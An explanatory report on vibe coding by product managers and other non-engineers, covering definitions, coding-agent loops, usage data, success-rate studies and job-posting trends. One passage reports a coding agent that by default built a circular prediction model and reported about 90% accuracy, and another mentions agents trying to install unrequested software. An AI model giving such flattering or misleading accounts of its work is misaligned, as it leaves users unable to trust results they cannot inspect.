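# Vibe coding by product managers and other non-engineers: will it be required, and how does it change teams?

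## What is vibe coding, and how was product work divided before it?

Vibe coding is building software by describing the wanted result to an artificial intelligence (AI) system in ordinary language, trying what it produces and asking for changes, while reading little or none of the code. Programmers do it for speed. Non-engineers, meaning people whose job is not software development and who have no professional training in it, can also do it. They include product managers, who decide what a product should do and why and coordinate the people designing and building it, and operations staff, who keep a company's daily processes running. If non-engineers can make working software themselves, employers may come to expect it of them, and their teams may need a different size and structure.

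### Where the term came from

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post on X, which *Vibe Coding* (Fowler, 2026) reprints in full. Large language models (LLMs), which generate the text in products such as ChatGPT, had become good enough at programming that Karpathy could "forget that the code even exists". He described speaking requests aloud, accepting every change without looking at it, and pasting error messages back to the model without comment. When the model could not fix a fault, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was good enough for throwaway weekend projects.

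The first vibe coder was an expert who could have read the code but chose not to, working on software that did not matter much. People who could not have read the code then took up the method, and its use was no longer limited to unimportant software. The name also soon spread to quite different kinds of work.

By March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison was already objecting to the use of "vibe coding" for all AI-assisted programming. *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (Willison, 2025) reserves the term for building software with an LLM without reviewing the code it writes. Willison considers it ordinary software development if the person has reviewed the code, tested it and can explain it to someone else, even if an LLM wrote it. Collins used a broader definition when it made "vibe coding" its Word of the Year for 2025. According to Kolirin (2025),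 in *‘Vibe coding’ named Collins Dictionary’s Word of the Year*, it defined the term as using AI "to assist with the writing of computer code", which also covers professionals who check every line.

Researchers use both a broad and a narrow definition of vibe coding. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources. Their minimum definition requires only that a person state the goal mainly in natural language and that an LLM write and revise the code over repeated turns. Their stricter definition, which is closer to Karpathy's, adds that the person reads the code little or not at all and accepts or rejects it mainly by how it behaves. They also found more checking than Karpathy's post would suggest. Of the 157 sources that described how people work, 69 reported some form of systematic validation, such as automated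 tests. These counts reflect what authors chose to write about, so they don't measure how often people check. Li, Hou and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 22 product professionals for *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, also count human debugging and verification as part of the practice.

AI tools now do some of the testing without being asked. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and checks the result. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) examined 335 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub whose creators had labelled them vibe-coded. It found tests in 42.9% of those created in 2025, 57.4% of those created in 2026, and 72.2% of those created in October and November 2026. One explanation the paper offers is that AI tools increasingly write and run tests by default.

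Hora and colleagues found tests in 52.8% of vibe-coded projects overall and in 57.0% of a random group of projects with similar age, language, activity and popularity, a difference that was not statistically significant. Around 90% of popular GitHub projects have tests, but much of the gap between them and vibe-coded projects probably comes from comparing small projects with famous ones. They did not assess whether the tests were any good, and a vibe coder may well have tests without knowing what they check.

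Karpathy's definition of vibe coding fits non-engineers if it is widened to allow testing. They judge the software by what it does, perhaps quite carefully, because they can't understand the code.

### Autocomplete, and what professionals do with the same tools

*Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development* (Meske, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of AI programming help that came before vibe coding. In one, a tool such as GitHub Copilot suggests the next lines or a whole function as a developer types, in grey text that the developer can accept or ignore. In the other, the developer asks a chatbot for a piece of code and fits it into the program by hand. Both require someone who knows where the code belongs, whereas a vibe coder describes the finished software and doesn't handle the code.

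Vibe coding is harder to distinguish from current professional practice because both use coding agents, AI systems that read files, write code, run it and correct errors over many steps from one instruction. The difference is in how people supervise the agents. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 more between August and October 2025. Nine of the 13, all doing familiar work, reviewed every change the agent made. Three were doing unfamiliar work and let the agent lead. They did not always read its code, but they watched its decisions closely and sceptically, and two of them refused add-on software it tried to install. Their approach was close to vibe coding, except that they knew from years of experience what to be suspicious of.

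Several writers have proposed a separate name for the supervised version. Fowler calls it "agentic programming", and Karpathy later suggested "agentic engineering". According to Osmani's *Agentic Engineering* (2026), this involves writing a plan before the first prompt, reviewing the agent's code as strictly as a colleague's, testing thoroughly, and remaining responsible for the system. Karpathy, quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, says that vibe coding raises the floor of what anyone can do in software, while agentic engineering preserves the professional standard.

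The distinction is useful, but it has started to become less clear. In May 2026, Willison (2026) admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* that he no longer read every line that agents wrote, even for serious software. He treated an agent much like another team in a large company, using its work without inspecting it until something broke. This made him uneasy because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose and can't answer for its mistakes. If experts stop reading the code too, they differ from product managers mostly in that they know which parts to check and can take responsibility for the result.

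### One session, step by step

By late 2026, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can navigate an existing codebase, edit and run the code, and complete whole development tasks with little human help. They often test their own changes, and a single instruction can trigger hundreds of actions.

An agent consists of an LLM, which chooses the next step, and ordinary software around it called the harness. The harness carries out the commands, collects their output and manages permissions, as ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains. The two run in a loop. At each turn, the model produces either a request to use a tool or a reply to the user, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026).

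Suppose a product manager has a file of a few thousand customer comments and wants to see what people complain about. The request might read, "Make a dashboard of last quarter's feedback. Group the complaints by topic, chart them by week, and let me click through to the comments."

1. The agent opens the file, finds a date, a comment and a customer name in each row, and draws up a plan: load the rows, sort the comments into topics, count them by week, build a web page. Some tools show the plan and wait for approval.
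2. It writes the code, usually as several files.
3. It runs the code, which fails because some dates put the day first and others the month. The error message goes back into the loop as fresh input. The agent changes how the program reads dates and runs it again, and may add a test that the topic counts add up.
4. When the program runs cleanly, the model produces a reply instead of another action, and the loop stops.
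5. The product manager opens the page. "Billing" towers over every other topic, which seems odd. A few clicks show that many of the billing comments are praise. The product manager asks for praise and complaints to be separated, and the loop starts again.

The person does the last step, which catches faults that show on the screen. If the new date handling silently drops every comment without a date, the chart still looks fine. The person could find this fault without reading code by comparing the total on the page with the number of rows in the file, but they would have to think of doing so. Fowler warns that users may never notice errors like this, and that a request for one improvement can break a part of the program nobody asked to change. Earlier checks therefore have to be repeated after each new request.

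Sessions can also stall. An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that a long run of actions can use it up. Siddeeq and colleagues found 96 sources with material on how sessions unfold. Half of these report people repeatedly prompting and patching without getting closer to their goal, and nearly as many report the model losing track of earlier instructions. An engineer can then inspect the code, while a non-engineer can rephrase the prompt, start again or ask for help.

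### How teams divided the work before

Without an agent, the same dashboard would have passed through several people. In a traditional product team, the product manager talked to customers, studied how they used the product, chose which problem to solve next and wrote a specification. A designer turned the specification into pictures of the screens, which were sometimes clickable but had no working program behind them. Engineers estimated the effort, wrote the software, released it and fixed it when it failed. To add a change to the shared code, an engineer submitted a pull request, which is a proposed change that waits for approval. Another engineer then did a code review, checking the change on behalf of the people who would be responsible for the code afterwards.

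A handoff happens when one role passes work to the next. Handoffs let people specialise, but they also lose information. A designer might not have heard a customer's complaint firsthand, and an engineer might find a case that the designs didn't cover, so they had to go back with questions and wait for answers. Small teams divided work less strictly, and many designers could write some code. But in most companies only engineers could build the working product, so everyone else had to wait for an engineer to have time for their ideas. A dashboard that saved one product manager an afternoon a month would rarely have been built before a feature that customers were paying for.

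Because building was more expensive than drawing, teams also researched, drew and reviewed designs at length before engineers started work. Willison recounts a talk by Jenny Wen, a design leader at the AI company Anthropic, who said that elaborate design processes exist because engineers might otherwise spend three months building the wrong thing. If building takes an afternoon, it can make sense to build first and discuss the result afterwards.

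Operations staff were mostly not part of this arrangement. Someone in a finance department who needed a form for approving refunds could send a request to the company's engineers or IT department and wait, or persuade a manager to buy a product that roughly met the need. Otherwise, they made do with a spreadsheet or a low-code tool, which let them assemble simple software from ready-made parts.

### Prototype, internal tool, production software

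How much this matters depends on what the software is for. A prototype is a working model made to test or show an idea and isn't meant for real customers. An internal tool, such as a report generator or an approval form, serves only a company's own staff. Production software is software that real customers or critical operations depend on.

An error in a prototype does little harm. The demonstration stalls or misleads the team, and someone throws the prototype away and makes another. Osmani lists prototypes among the proper uses of vibe coding, along with one-off tools used only by the person who made them. If the dashboard runs on invented comments and is meant to show whether a weekly chart would be useful, the missing dates hardly matter.

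Internal tools vary widely in risk. Once colleagues rely on the dashboard to decide what to fix next, a wrong count can lead a team to spend a month on the wrong problem, and colleagues who did not build it have no particular reason to doubt it. The comments also include customers' names. Willison advises beginners to keep vibe coding to projects where little can go wrong, and warns especially about private data, passwords and other secrets, and services that charge by use, where people have accidentally run up bills of thousands of dollars. A lunch rota involves none of these, but a refund form may involve all of them. Whatever its makers call it, the form is production software if refunds cannot go out without it.

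Errors in production software affect people who never agreed to the risk and may have no way to notice it. A fault can expose personal information or stop a service in the middle of the night. Someone then has to find, contain and repair the failure, which is called incident response, and engineers usually take turns being on call for it. The software also has to keep working through years of changes. Fowler points out that badly organised code is hard to modify even for an LLM, and recommends vibe coding for disposable software whose few users understand and accept the risks.

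Software can move from one of these kinds to another without any change to its code. A prototype is in production once a product manager shares a link with the sales team and a salesperson forwards it to a customer. People can't tell from its appearance whether it is ready for that, because an agent writes tidy documentation and plenty of tests either way. Willison can now produce such a project in half an hour but can't tell by looking whether it is sound, so he has come to put more trust in software that somebody has used every day for two weeks.

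## Who builds software with AI without programming training, and how often does it work?

Companies that sell coding agents rarely know whether a customer has any training in programming, so they have to infer it from what the customer asks for and sometimes a job title. They see the session in which someone builds a piece of software, but not what happens to it afterwards. Their data cover far more people than any experiment does, but experiments are better at showing whether the software does what it should.

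### Who uses coding agents

OpenAI makes both the chatbot ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, so its researchers can see who has moved from one to the other. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, divided users into three groups: individuals on free or paid personal plans, people with an account through their organisation, and OpenAI's own staff. They counted how many active users of either product had used Codex in the previous 28 days. They also measured how much of the two products' output came from Codex, counting it in tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. The results for June 2026 were:

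| Group | Active users who used Codex | Share of output from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with organisational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Codex's share of output is much larger than its share of users because its users rely on it heavily. Under 1% of ChatGPT's individual users use Codex, which is still a lot of people, but most of the others only chat with AI. OpenAI's staff have no limits on use and many colleagues to learn from, so their use shows how far adoption can go in ideal conditions.

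The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with faster growth among non-developers than among developers. Non-developers started from a small base, though, so they may still be a minority of users. Johnston and colleagues measured growth from August 2025, a few months after Codex came out as a tool for programmers.

The word "non-developer" is also misleading. The researchers used an AI model to label people's requests as software development, other work or personal use, and gave each user the label that had come up most often in the past 30 days. "Developer" therefore describes what someone mostly does with Codex, not their job or training. A product manager who spends the month building dashboards counts as a developer, while an engineer who mostly uses Codex to write memos does not. The fast-growing non-developers are people who use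 a coding agent mainly for things like documents, spreadsheets and hobbies. Some of them also build software, but the growth figure doesn't show how many, and it excludes the non-engineers who vibe code most, because they count as developers.

The researchers checked the labels against the job titles of a small sample of employees. More than 90% of the engineers were labeled developers, and more than 90% of the sales staff were labeled general office workers. A product manager who codes is harder to classify than either group.

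By this measure, developers made up about two thirds of Codex users with organisational accounts and nearly 60% of individual users. People doing product or project management made up 7% of the organisational users, more than any other non-developer group, and 4% of the individual users. People doing operations or administration made up 2% of each. Only 17.3% of people with organisational accounts used Codex, so Codex users doing product or project management were roughly one in 80 of all people with such accounts.

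For some organisations, Johnston and colleagues also had data on job titles, which are a better guide to what someone does. The average engineer at these organisations got 26.8% of their AI output from Codex, five times the share at the start of 2026. The average was 15.2% for data and analytics staff and only 1.9% for legal staff. But Codex produced 17.6% of the legal staff's combined AI output, because a few of them use it a great deal and most don't use it at all.

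Offices can evidently switch to coding agents very quickly, but much of what they do with them is ordinary office work rather than building software. Across job titles, both at OpenAI and elsewhere, the largest part of Codex's output was for "engineering operations", which covers setting up the environment programs run in, managing stored code, releasing software and running scheduled jobs. A finance analyst who asks Codex to rerun a report every Monday would fall into this category without having built an app. Sales, marketing and recruiting staff at outside organisations often used Codex to produce documents, presentations and spreadsheets. At OpenAI, its uses included product work, recruiting and sales. In OpenAI functions such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of AI output rose from almost nothing in January 2026 to about 20% in early April, and then to about 75% within a month.

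People are also asking AI to do larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more without AI. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. An AI model estimated these times from the requests of a small sample of users, so the figures measure how much people attempted, not how much they completed.

Platforms that cater to beginners have a different mix of users. Replit lets people build apps by chatting with an AI, and Amjad Masad, who runs it, claimed in 2025 that 75% of its customers never write a line of code. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) cites this as evidence that vibe coding has made it possible for people without technical skills to build software. It may well have, but the figure doesn't show how many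 of Replit's customers can't code, because many trained programmers no longer write code by hand either.

*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) asked 162 vibe coders about their experience and sorted them into non-coders, novices and professional developers. Non-coders mostly valued being able to make software at all, while novices wanted to learn and experiment. Professionals used vibe coding for work more often than the other groups. People without training may therefore do much of their building outside their jobs, where an employer would neither see it nor benefit from it.

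### How often sessions succeed

The most extensive evidence on success comes from *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. The paper covers about 400,000 sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, an AI model read and classified the transcripts, and the researchers saw only totals.

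The model inferred each person's occupation from clues such as file names, the documents they mentioned and their vocabulary. It was instructed not to treat coding as a sign of a coding job, so if a lawyer wrote a script to search contracts for missing clauses, the session belonged under legal occupations. The model could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software and mathematical occupations were the largest group, followed by business and finance; arts, design and media; management; and science. The fastest-growing occupations outside software were management, sales and legal.

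The model also rated how expert the person seemed at the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating depends on the task, not seniority. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner at that task. An accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice when the script gets an unusual case wrong.

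A session counted as a success if the model judged that the person had done what they set out to do. For a "verified success", the transcript also had to contain firm evidence, such as tests passing, code saved to the project's history, or the user explicitly saying that the result was right. Anthropic left out the sessions with no clear goal, about 8% of the total, when it calculated these rates:

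| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Producing code, software occupations | 34% | 89% |
| Producing code, all other occupations | 29% | 88% |
| All kinds of work, novice at the task | 15% | 77% |
| All kinds of work, intermediate or above | 28–33% | 91–92% |

The rates by expertise are adjusted for differences between sessions in the kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, and for whether the person worked in software.

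The true rate at which people outside software get working software must lie between 29% and 88%, depending on how well the software has to work. The 29% counts only verified successes, and many of the other sessions probably produced something useful without leaving firm evidence in the transcript. The 88% includes sessions in which the person got only part of what they wanted.

Occupation made little difference to success. In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups had a verified success rate within seven percentage points of software workers', and managers' rate was slightly higher than software workers'. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent because they are used to delegating, or that they may be more likely to say when they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success. The five-point gap between software workers and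 everyone else may also partly reflect how success is verified, since programmers routinely save their work in ways that leave a record. The gap almost disappears under the looser measure.

Expertise at the task made much more difference. Moving from novice to intermediate roughly doubled the rate of verified success, while moving from intermediate to expert added little.

Novices did particularly badly in sessions where something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test or repeated attempts at the same thing. They reached verified success in 4% of these sessions, compared with 15% for experts. They also gave up more often, with 19% of their troubled sessions failing without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These figures understate the gap, because experts' troubled sessions tended to involve harder work, on tasks that Anthropic estimated were worth about twice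 as much.

Claude also did more work per prompt for people with more expertise. A typical prompt from a novice led Claude to take about five actions and write 600 words, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Across all sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. This division of labour should suit non-engineers who know their own field, because it leaves them the decisions they understand.

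Anthropic goes further and concludes that expertise in the subject, rather than coding skill, makes people effective with Claude Code. Its data only partly support this, because the expertise scale doesn't separate knowledge of the subject from knowledge of code. An accountant's knowledge of accounting and an engineer's knowledge of a codebase both raise the score. When the task is to change an existing program, being an expert means knowing that program, and Anthropic's example of an expert request shows deep familiarity with the code and its technical setting.

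The rating may also be partly circular, because the same transcript is used to judge both the user's expertise and the outcome. If a session goes smoothly, Claude has less reason to correct the user, so the user looks more expert. This may explain some of the difference between 15% and 28–33%, and comparing sessions of similar type and value doesn't remove the problem.

Occupation is a clearer indicator of coding background, but people without software jobs may still have programming training. Scientists often learn to program, as do many people in finance, and some managers used to be engineers. The 29% figure covers people who work outside software, an unknown share of whom could have read the code. The occupational groups are also too broad to give a separate figure for product managers.

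### What happens when researchers set the task

Thorgeirsson and colleagues controlled more closely who was building and what they built. They recruited 100 students from ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich, about half of them in engineering and technology. All had taken an introductory computer science course and had used language models for programming tasks. In a 105-minute lab session, the students took tests of computer science, writing and general reasoning, and did three vibe coding tasks.

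For each task, the students explored a small working app and then had an AI agent copy it or add features to it. They had no written specification, so they had to work out what the app did and describe it in their own words. One app handled courses and exams, another handled meal planning, and the third was a toy with meaningless labels, so that students couldn't get most of its features by naming a familiar kind of app. The students could see and try the program as it developed, but the researchers hid the code, blurring it even while the agent was writing it. One of the researchers then graded the apps feature by feature, without knowing who had made them.

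Students who did better on the computer science test also tended to make better apps. The correlation was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.29 for writing skill, which two graders marked from a short essay explaining a technical idea to a non-expert. These effects are moderate to small. Together, the two skills accounted for about 21% of the differences in app quality between students, and the unique contribution of computer science was roughly twice that of writing.

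General reasoning explained some of these correlations. Adjusting for it reduced the correlation with computer science to 0.28, which was still statistically significant, and the correlation with writing to 0.19, which was not. The evidence that learning to write well would make someone a better vibe coder is therefore fairly weak. The evidence for learning computer science is stronger, but it can't show that taking a course causes the improvement.

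Nobody could see the code, so knowledge of programming must have helped in some other way. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science may teach people to break a problem into parts, or give them more exact words for what they want. An expert graded the prompts without knowing how the apps had turned out. Better prompts went with better apps, with a correlation of 0.48, which is stronger than the link with either test. Prompt quality could also account for about half of the relationship between writing skill and performance.

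Practice with chatbots did not seem to help, since students who used language models more often did somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.26). The researchers don't know why. Frequent use may weaken people's writing, or weaker writers may turn to AI more.

On average the students earned about 45% of the available marks, and the best got 83%. This is a poor result for people with some training, working on apps chosen to be feasible in 10 to 15 minutes, though several were close to a solution when time ran out. They used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The agents available by late 2026 are far more capable, so the same prompts would very likely produce better apps now. It is less clear whether the gap between students would also shrink, since a better model still can't include a feature the student never mentioned.

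The study had no group without any training, but *Code for All* (2026), a paper about a vibe coding hackathon, describes an entry by people with no coding experience. The paper reports that they finished a working web app, building on an example from the workshop beforehand. This is a single entry that the paper chose as a case study, so it shows that beginners can succeed but not that they usually do.

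### Why the two sets of results can both be right

In Anthropic's data, people outside software do almost as well as software workers, while in the Zurich laboratory, people who know more computer science do better. These findings come from quite different situations, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

The people in Anthropic's data chose to use Claude Code, while the students did tasks that researchers gave them. Someone in marketing who opens Claude Code probably likes trying new tools and has a task that seems suitable. If early attempts go badly, they may stop using it, and the data then misses the failures they would have had later. If a company told its whole marketing department to start vibe coding, the department would include people who would never have tried it on their own, so its success rate would probably be lower than that of the marketing staff in Anthropic's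 data.

People also choose what to build. An accountant who automates their own monthly report already knows what the right answer looks like, while a student copying an unfamiliar meal planner has to discover it. The accountant can also decide to accept a simple table if the agent produces one instead of the interactive chart they had imagined, whereas the researcher graded the students' apps against a fixed list of features and took off marks for anything missing.

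The studies also compare different things. Anthropic compares the averages of large occupational groups, while Thorgeirsson and colleagues compare individuals who have all had some training. Two occupations can have similar averages even if, within each, people who understand computing better get better results. Knowledge of computing could therefore help a product manager even if the typical engineer does little better than the typical product manager.

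Anthropic and the Zurich study agree that precise instructions matter. Anthropic treats them as one sign of an expert, and in the Zurich study good prompts were the best predictor of success. People can learn to be precise about what they want by studying computer science or by dealing with invoices or customer complaints for years. This would explain why an accountant can do well without any programming background, and why a person with neither kind of experience does badly.

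Neither study followed the software after the session, and Anthropic says it can't tell whether anyone used the code or threw it away. A session can end with passing tests and a happy user but produce a tool that breaks the following month or exposes private data. The dashboard that silently drops every comment without a date could count as a verified success if the product manager says it looks right. A user's approval is weaker evidence when the user can't see what is wrong, which is more often true of non-engineers than of programmers. The 29% for people outside software may therefore include more hidden failures than the 34% for software workers.

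A much larger experiment addresses the problem of who chooses to take part. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services and consulting company to different levels of AI help. Of these, 2,556 were non-coders from functions such as sales and marketing, who typically had no formal coding skills. Half of the non-coders were assigned a weaker model, and the other half could also use two stronger ones. The other employees were developers and senior technical staff, some of whom got no AI. The researchers thought it unfair to ask non-coders to program without AI, so they set the non-coders' no-AI score to zero instead of measuring it.

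All participants were to attempt 14 programming tasks in one day in August 2026, adding features to an internal application that neither they nor the AI models had seen before. Automated tests would grade the results, so participants' satisfaction with their own work would not affect the score. They would be able to see how many tests their code passed but not what the tests checked. For half of the tasks, they would get a formal specification. For the other half, they would get the transcript of an interview in which a non-technical colleague explained what was needed, and would have to work out the requirements themselves.

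As the experiment began, Bennett and colleagues registered their predictions that AI would help people more if they had more coding knowledge, and would help everyone less when the requirements came as an interview. If they are right about coding knowledge, AI would widen the gap between programmers and non-programmers on tasks of this kind. But the researchers excluded any task that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt when given the formal specification. Much of what a product manager or an operations team wants, such as a simple form or a chart, is easy enough that it would have been excluded. Because the experiment tests non-coders on work where the AI needs help, their scores would understate how well they do on simpler tools.

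### Finishing a task without understanding it

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, on what people know about their work once an agent has done it. Five product managers, five designers, five software engineers and five data scientists at a large technology company did the same task with the same coding agent. The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists. Participants had 30 minutes for it, while job applicants had had several days.

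They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions pointed out that the data didn't record who had left, so anyone building the model had to invent a stand-in for leaving. If the agent assumes that people with few meetings are the ones who leave, and then uses the number of meetings to predict who leaves, the model will be right nearly every time. But that accuracy only shows that the model matches the agent's own rule, not that it can predict real departures. The researchers had found beforehand that, by default, the agent made this sort of mistake and reported an accuracy of around 90%.

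Fifteen of the 20 participants produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had the flaw. The flaw wasn't visible on the screen, so a non-engineer who judges software by what it does would see a program that runs and an impressive score.

Ma and colleagues divided the participants into experts and novices by skill in data science, not job title. Two of the five product managers counted as experts, and four of the five software engineers counted as novices. The study is therefore a useful test of what data science knowledge contributes, whether or not the person is a programmer.

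Half of the novices produced a program that ran from start to finish with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. But on questions about what they had made, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. Four of the seven experts who could be asked were able to explain which information their model used, compared with only one of ten novices. Two experts and no novices noticed that their model was circular. The experts' work also scored somewhat higher for validity, at 59% against 50%, although with so few people that difference could easily be chance.

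Knowing the subject did not guarantee that people understood their work. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding, and the experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent. One of them gave it to several agents at once and ran out of time before looking at the result. People who understood their work well had usually explored the data themselves and broken the task into steps. This took time, and their work was on average less than half as complete as that of the others. With a few days instead of 30 minutes, they might have finished more of the work and still understood it.

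The sample is small and comes from one company, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the pattern fits the survey of 162 vibe coders, which concluded that vibe coding spreads the ability to make software more widely than the ability to evaluate it. The pattern also suggests why non-engineers can be so successful by Anthropic's measures, since they often finish and transcripts show completion best.

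Participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI and were comfortable delegating to it felt much more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid than anyone else's. If a manager asks a colleague whether their new tool works, the answer may therefore reflect the colleague's attitude to AI more than the quality of the tool.

Two of the designers produced everything the task asked for but scored zero on understanding. They hadn't realised that the data lacked any record of who had left, and they couldn't explain how their models worked. One of them told the researchers that completing the task wasn't very hard, but "to complete the task well is a different question entirely".

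## Do employers already require it of product managers and other non-engineers?

Most employers don't yet require non-engineers to build software with AI, at least not in writing. Many mention AI in job advertisements, but few ask for this skill. Some technology companies test it when they interview product managers, mostly for jobs on AI products. Several large employers count AI use in performance reviews, though AI use can mean anything from summarising a meeting to making an app. In some workplaces, building software with AI has become normal even though no rule requires it.

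An employer can require vibe coding in four ways: by naming it in the job advertisement, testing it in the interview, counting it in performance reviews, or letting colleagues come to expect it. Advertisements and interviews affect applicants, while reviews affect current employees. An unwritten expectation can affect both, and a product manager may not notice it until everyone else brings a working prototype to a meeting.

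### What employers put in job advertisements

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, searches US job postings for AI-related terms. It found them in 4.2% of postings in December 2025, nearly 5% at the end of February 2026 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026) and 5.4% in April (Indeed Hiring Lab, *US Labor Market Snapshot*, 2026). Employers in some other countries mention AI more often. The share was about one in ten in Ireland (TechBuzz Ireland, 2026) and 11.7% in India in September 2025 (Tech Observer, *AI job ads in India hit record share, Indeed data show*).

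Employers may mention AI in a job posting for reasons that have little to do with the job. Indeed Hiring Lab analysed the words around AI terms in several hundred thousand postings from July 2024 to June 2025. In 52% of the postings that mentioned AI, the employer mainly discussed developing AI or using it directly. In 13.6%, the employer mainly discussed recruitment; one restaurant, for example, sent applicants to an AI hiring platform. About a quarter had no clear theme. Some of these employers called themselves "AI-first" without explaining what the new employee would do with AI. Cory Stahle, an economist at the lab, thinks many employers "don't necessarily know what they want to do with AI", as Ticong (2026) reports in *AI Is Becoming a Default Job Requirement, Indeed Report Finds*.

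PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) used a narrower measure and found that 2.8% of US job postings collected by the data company Lightcast in 2025 required AI skills. That was more than a million postings, 66% more than in 2024. PwC's growth figures imply that roughly nine in ten were for "AI users", who need general AI literacy or the ability to apply AI in their work. The rest were for "AI developers", who need advanced skills. Neither category separates out jobs that involve building software with a coding agent, and PwC counts even prompt engineering (writing effective instructions for a model) as an advanced skill.

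Suppose three companies advertise for a product manager. One describes itself as AI-first, another wants experience managing AI products, and the third wants someone who will build prototypes with a coding agent. All three mention AI, two require AI skills, and only one requires building with AI.

The largest count for product managers comes from InterviewStack, which runs a job board and sells interview preparation. InterviewStack's *How Generative AI Is Changing the Product Manager Role in 2026* (2026) covers 15,286 product manager postings that were active in May 2026. Of these, 22.6% mentioned some kind of AI skill and 15.7% mentioned generative AI skills, a category that includes language models and the agents built on them. InterviewStack calls the 15.7% a requirement, but its method counts any skill named in the job description, so some of these skills may be optional.

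Most of the generative AI skills on InterviewStack's list are for managing AI products. AI agents appear in 8.6% of the postings, generative AI in general in 4.8%, and large language models in 4.1%. InterviewStack says companies that mention agents want product managers who can decide how an agent should work, where a person should check it and how to measure its reliability. The 15.7% isn't even a rough measure of demand for vibe coding, because a product manager could do all of this without building anything, or could build prototypes every day for a product with no AI in it.

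The share of postings that mention AI skills also depends on method. InterviewStack's *Product Manager Skills Companies Want in 2026* (2026) uses the same job board and month as the larger analysis but covers only 9,617 postings. It found machine learning or AI skills in 14.1% of them, compared with 22.6% in the larger analysis. The two analyses evidently classified jobs or skills differently.

Employers ask for building skills less often than for AI skills. In the smaller InterviewStack analysis, 5.8% of product manager postings mentioned prototyping and 5.1% mentioned programming languages. Prototyping can also mean making clickable pictures of screens, so fewer than 5.8% probably used the word to mean working software made with AI. Some employers may ask for the same skill in different words.

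The closest thing to a direct count is for designers. InterviewStack's *Product Designers in 2026* (2026) lists "AI-assisted development" as a separate skill and found it in 30 of 2,739 postings, or 1.1%. Generative AI skills of any kind appeared in 18.3%. AI-assisted development isn't on InterviewStack's list of the top AI skills for product managers, where the least common skill listed appeared in 1.1% of postings. If InterviewStack also searched the product manager postings for AI-assisted development, it appeared in at most about 1% of them.

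A few employers explicitly ask for it. The careers site Corvi quotes a product or design posting that tells applicants to "use AI coding tools to creatively prototype and test ideas with real users". But having "AI" in a job title doesn't reliably indicate that the employer wants this. Many "AI PM" jobs are ordinary product manager jobs at companies whose products have some AI features, according to the University of Florida's *What is an AI Product Manager?* (2026). BestHub's *What Real AI Product Managers Look Like* reports that one person analyzed 200 Chinese postings for AI product managers and concluded that 70% of the jobs didn't really need AI knowledge.

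### Which jobs and which employers

Employers mention AI much more often when they advertise for product managers than for most other non-engineers. Corvi searched 528,697 postings for AI and machine learning terms in August 2026, with these results for some of the jobs and groups of jobs:

| Job or group of jobs | Postings checked | Share mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data and analytics | 7,366 | 36.8% |
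| Product management | 2,553 | 26.0% |
| Design and creative | 1,590 | 17.5% |
| Marketing and sales | 37,173 | 7.5% |
| Finance and risk | 28,178 | 4.2% |
| Business operations | 79,764 | 2.3% |
| All postings | 528,697 | 4.1% |

Corvi warns that a mention doesn't prove that the job requires AI skills. The analysts at the top of the table include people who build machine learning systems or write code for work, so their high share doesn't mean that employers are asking people without programming training to build more.

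Indeed's figures for December 2025 show a similar order, with AI terms in 45% of job postings in data and analytics, 14.9% in marketing, 8.8% in human resources and 6% in accounting. The marketing and human resources shares had doubled or nearly doubled within a year, so employers are adding AI to office jobs quickly, but from a low level.

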